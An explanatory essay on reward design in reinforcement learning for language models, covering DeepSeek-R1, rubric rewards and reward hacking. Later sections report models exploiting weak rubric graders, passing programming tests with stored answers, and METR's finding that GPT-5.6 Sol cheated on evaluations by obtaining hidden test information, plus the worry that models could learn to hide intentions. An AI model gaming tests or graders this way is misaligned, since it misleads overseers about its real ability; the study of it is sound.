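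A model can increase its reward by checking its work. For example, if its first attempt is right 60% of the time and checking corrects half of its errors, its success rate rises to 80% and its average accuracy reward rises from 0.6 to 0.8. The reward does not penalize extra tokens, so even a check that rarely finds an error is worth making until the answer reaches the length limit. A later model, DeepSeek-R1, sometimes reasoned at excessive length about simple questions, as one would expect from this incentive.

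The researchers measured the change by counting words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", which three experts had chosen as signs of reflection. The count rose five- to sevenfold. Longer answers contain more of most words, so some of that rise may be due to length alone.

The word "wait" was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. Guo and colleagues treat this as a clear case of the model developing its own strategies. However, *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the researchers doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, and that accuracy and answer length both jumped then. The higher limit may have contributed to the change in style.

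The designers also prompted the model to reason before answering, and the format term rewarded it for keeping to that structure. They did not specify what the reasoning should contain.

A model can score well on old competitions partly because it has memorized the problems. DeepSeek removed training texts that shared a run of ten words with a test question, but this filter misses paraphrases. The 2025 AIME is a better test because it appeared after training. DeepSeek-R1 solved 75% of the 2025 problems, compared with 79.8% for 2024, so most of its skill carried over to new problems of the same kind.

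### What pretraining supplied

In early experiments with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, DeepSeek's researchers saw no meaningful improvement on AIME problems from the same reward. These models tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Models with 32 billion parameters or more improved substantially.

Another model with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2-Math-7B, later reached 22.3% on the 2024 AIME after similar training, so size was not the only factor. Its ordinary version, tuned to follow instructions, scored 7.9%. The researchers chose Qwen2-Math-7B because it was released before the first reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, and so could not have learned such a model's style. DeepSeek had trained its own base model on web pages containing many answers written by OpenAI's models, and the base model may have learned some reasoning habits from them.

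A rise in score doesn't prove that the reward taught the skill. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which language models improved substantially even with spurious rewards. In such cases, training presumably brings out abilities the model already has. DeepSeek's researchers also believe that pretrained models have a lot of unused potential, which hard questions and a reliable check on the answers can release.

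For smaller models, good examples worked better than the simple reward. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, while a model of the same size scored 72.6% after learning to imitate 800,000 answers generated with DeepSeek-R1. The second model learned a style of reasoning directly from the examples, much as DeepMind's later humanoids learned a way of moving from recordings of people.

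### Mixed languages and a reward term against them

DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes switched between English and Chinese while reasoning, which made its reasoning hard to read. A correct answer earned the same reward whatever languages the reasoning used, and the pretraining text was mostly English and Chinese. Someone reading the reward's definition could have seen that it allowed any language, but could not have predicted from it that the model would mix the two.

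For DeepSeek-R1, the researchers first trained the base model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. They then used reinforcement learning with an added term:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

Suppose a model answers correctly 70% of the time when it reasons entirely in English, and 75% of the time when a fifth of the words are Chinese. Under the accuracy reward alone, mixing languages earns 0.05 points more on average. With the language term added, English earns an average of 0.70 + 1 = 1.70 points and mixing earns 0.75 + 0.80 = 1.55, so reasoning entirely in English now earns the higher reward.

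GRPO can give a small difference in language a large effect on training. Suppose all 16 answers to a question are correct, but eight are entirely in English and eight are 98% English. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the first eight an advantage of 1 and the others −1. These are the same advantages that right and wrong answers get when a group is evenly split between them. So on questions the model already solves reliably, the language term determines most of the update.

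The researchers tested the term on one smaller model, with 7 billion parameters. Without the term, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. Adding it kept the language consistent and left maths scores about the same, but coding scores fell slightly.

Comparing DeepSeek-R1-Zero with DeepSeek-R1 can't show how much the language term alone lowered performance, because DeepSeek-R1 also learned from examples and from other rewards. The table shows percentage scores at each stage. The Chinese olympiad is the 2024 Chinese National High School Mathematics Olympiad, and AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's response to an open-ended request.

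| Stage | AIME 2024 | Chinese olympiad | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 24.7 |
| Base model after readable examples | 59.0 | 58.0 | 50.1 |
| After reinforcement learning with the language term | 74.0 | 73.9 | 55.8 |
| After a larger set of examples | 78.1 | 77.3 | 62.1 |
| Finished DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 87.6 |

Guo and colleagues attribute the weak maths scores in the second row to the small number of examples. The finished model was much better at ordinary requests, but it still scored below DeepSeek-R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad.

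The last stage added learned reward models for helpfulness and safety, since no program can check whether a letter is tactful. The researchers used these rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training with them could lead to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming. This supports their decision to keep such rewards out of the main reasoning training.

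### Rewards for individual steps

A check on the final answer gives no credit for a solution with nine correct steps and one mistake. A process reward model, a network that scores each step, could give that credit and show where the solution went wrong. Like other dense rewards, it might speed up learning.

DeepSeek's researchers tried rewarding individual reasoning steps and gave it up for three reasons. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was correct. They also concluded that training would inevitably lead the model to exploit a learned judge. Their process reward model was good at picking the best of several finished answers, but its benefit in large-scale training was small compared with the extra computation. They say their failure doesn't prove that step rewards can't work.

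A carelessly designed step reward could also recreate the bicycle's problem. Suppose a model earns 1 point for the right answer and 0.1 for each correct step. Writing 20 true but useless statements would then earn 2 points, more than the right answer does.

### Graded rubrics

Many useful tasks have no single correct answer. A good reply to a medical question has to be accurate, complete and clear, and should probably say when to see a doctor. A rubric divides these qualities into criteria, and a language model acting as a grader decides which ones an answer meets. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use this formula in one version of their method:

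reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

An answer check is a rubric with one criterion. The longer rubrics in the study had 7 to 20 criteria. A language model wrote these separately for each question, using a reference answer. The researchers chose the weights by hand, giving 1.0 to essential criteria, 0.7 to important ones, 0.3 to optional ones and 0.9 to avoiding a known pitfall.

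These weights can give an answer with the wrong diagnosis the same score as one with the right diagnosis. Suppose a rubric has one criterion of each kind, and the essential one is the correct diagnosis. An answer with the wrong diagnosis that meets the other three criteria earns 1.9/2.9, or 0.66. An answer with the right diagnosis that avoids the pitfall but omits the other two points also earns 0.66. Most doctors would probably prefer the second answer.

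Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed weights could be brittle. They got their best results by showing the rubric to the grader and letting it choose one overall score. They compared this with simpler rewards on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, a test that uses criteria written by doctors:

| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall score from a grader | 23.9% |
| Overall score from a grader with a reference answer | 31.7% |
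| Overall score from a grader with a rubric | 35.9% |

The test uses rubrics, which may favour a model trained on them. But on multiple-choice science questions, training with rubrics also worked better than training with a plain overall score. The comparison covers only different ways of using a grader, so it doesn't show that rubrics work better than checking answers when that is possible.

Applying the same general criteria, such as being concise and correct, to every question did worse than using rubrics written for each question. The general criteria missed what particular questions required. A generic reward worked for DeepSeek's maths problems partly because each problem already had its own answer to check against.

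### Two ways to exploit a rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues tested what happens when a model is trained heavily to satisfy a rubric. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong grader. Three stronger models then judged the same answers against the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured the share of the grader's newly credited criteria that all three judges rejected.

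With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The grader often gave full credit when an answer contained only one of two required points, implied a point without stating it, or covered the right topic without making the required claim. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. Models with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak medical grader about as much as the smaller model did. In some of Pan and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, larger networks did more damage than smaller ones.

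Under the weak grader, the training reward kept rising until the end, although the judges' scores had already levelled off or begun to fall. A designer who watched only the reward would have trained for too long.

A strong grader can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. In the medical test with the strong grader, the three judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric. Without it, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

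The researchers suspect that the rubrics caused this by rewarding content much more than they penalised errors. About 90% of the weight was on things an answer should contain, and less than 9% on faults it should avoid. It is easier to list the facts that belong in an answer than all the ways it could mislead or ramble. Their evidence is only correlational, the judges were AI models, and each setting had only one training run. Still, the pattern resembles Pan and colleagues' finding that missing or badly chosen terms did more harm than wrong weights.

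### Varied tasks and transfer

DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained mainly on reasoning and remained weak at writing and open-ended questions. Similarly, reinforcement learning with the language term raised the model's AIME score by 15 points but its AlpacaEval score by less than 6.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested transfer more carefully by varying the reward and the source of the training questions (maths, several subjects, conversation or mixtures) while keeping the algorithm and the number of questions fixed. Training with verifiable rewards improved reasoning, but its benefit for conversation levelled off far below that of a learned reward model. Training on open-ended requests with a learned reward model improved conversation and brought large gains in reasoning and coding.

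This suggests that the kind of variety matters more than the number of questions. Another thousand maths problems may not teach a model to write better letters, just as another thousand CoinRun levels with the coin at the end didn't teach the agent to look for the coin. However, the two main approaches differed in both their questions and their rewards, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the transfer came from each.

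Developers now train models on a much wider range of tasks than DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained on. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a single stage of training with verifiable rewards on tasks that include mathematics, office work, software engineering, search, safety and chat. For some tasks, the developers also varied the harness, the software through which a model uses tools and sees the results. They report that this made the model more robust and less dependent on one harness. The reasoning is the same as for domain randomisation in robots. But this is the developers' own account, and it is more about familiar tasks in new settings than about new kinds of task.

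### Passing the tests without solving the task

Programming tests check only a sample of what the code should do. Suppose a model has to write a program that gives the number of days in any month of an ordinary year, and the tests cover January, February and April. A program that stores only those three answers passes every test and earns full reward. If a program has to pass every test to earn any reward, one that calculates all 12 months but gets April wrong earns nothing, even though it is more useful.

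More varied tests can fix this fault. If each test picks a month at random, the program with three stored answers has a 25% chance of passing one test and about a one-in-a-million chance of passing ten. But varied tests don't help if the model can find out what they contain or interfere with the scoring. The weakness is then in the environment, like the physics errors that the hide-and-seek agents exploited.

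Models can also behave this way when they are only being evaluated. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reported in June that it had detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic harness. METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a forbidden strategy. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers.

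METR was trying to measure the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains, the test has more than 100 programming tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a whole day. The result depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
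|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The estimate comes from a curve that relates success to task length. If a model seems to succeed at most of the longest tasks, the curve falls to 50% at some length beyond them, where there are no data. Discarding the attempts left several informative long tasks with no results. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Other test scores and the general trend led it to believe the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

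The post does not show which training reward caused the cheating, or whether verifiable rewards were responsible. METR notes that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can also affect how often a model cheats. Finding the cause would require comparing models that differ only in their training rewards.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was easy to see, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. It credited OpenAI for not training against the model's written reasoning, because penalising suspicious reasoning could teach a model to hide its intentions. METR might be more worried by a future model that cheated much less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection.
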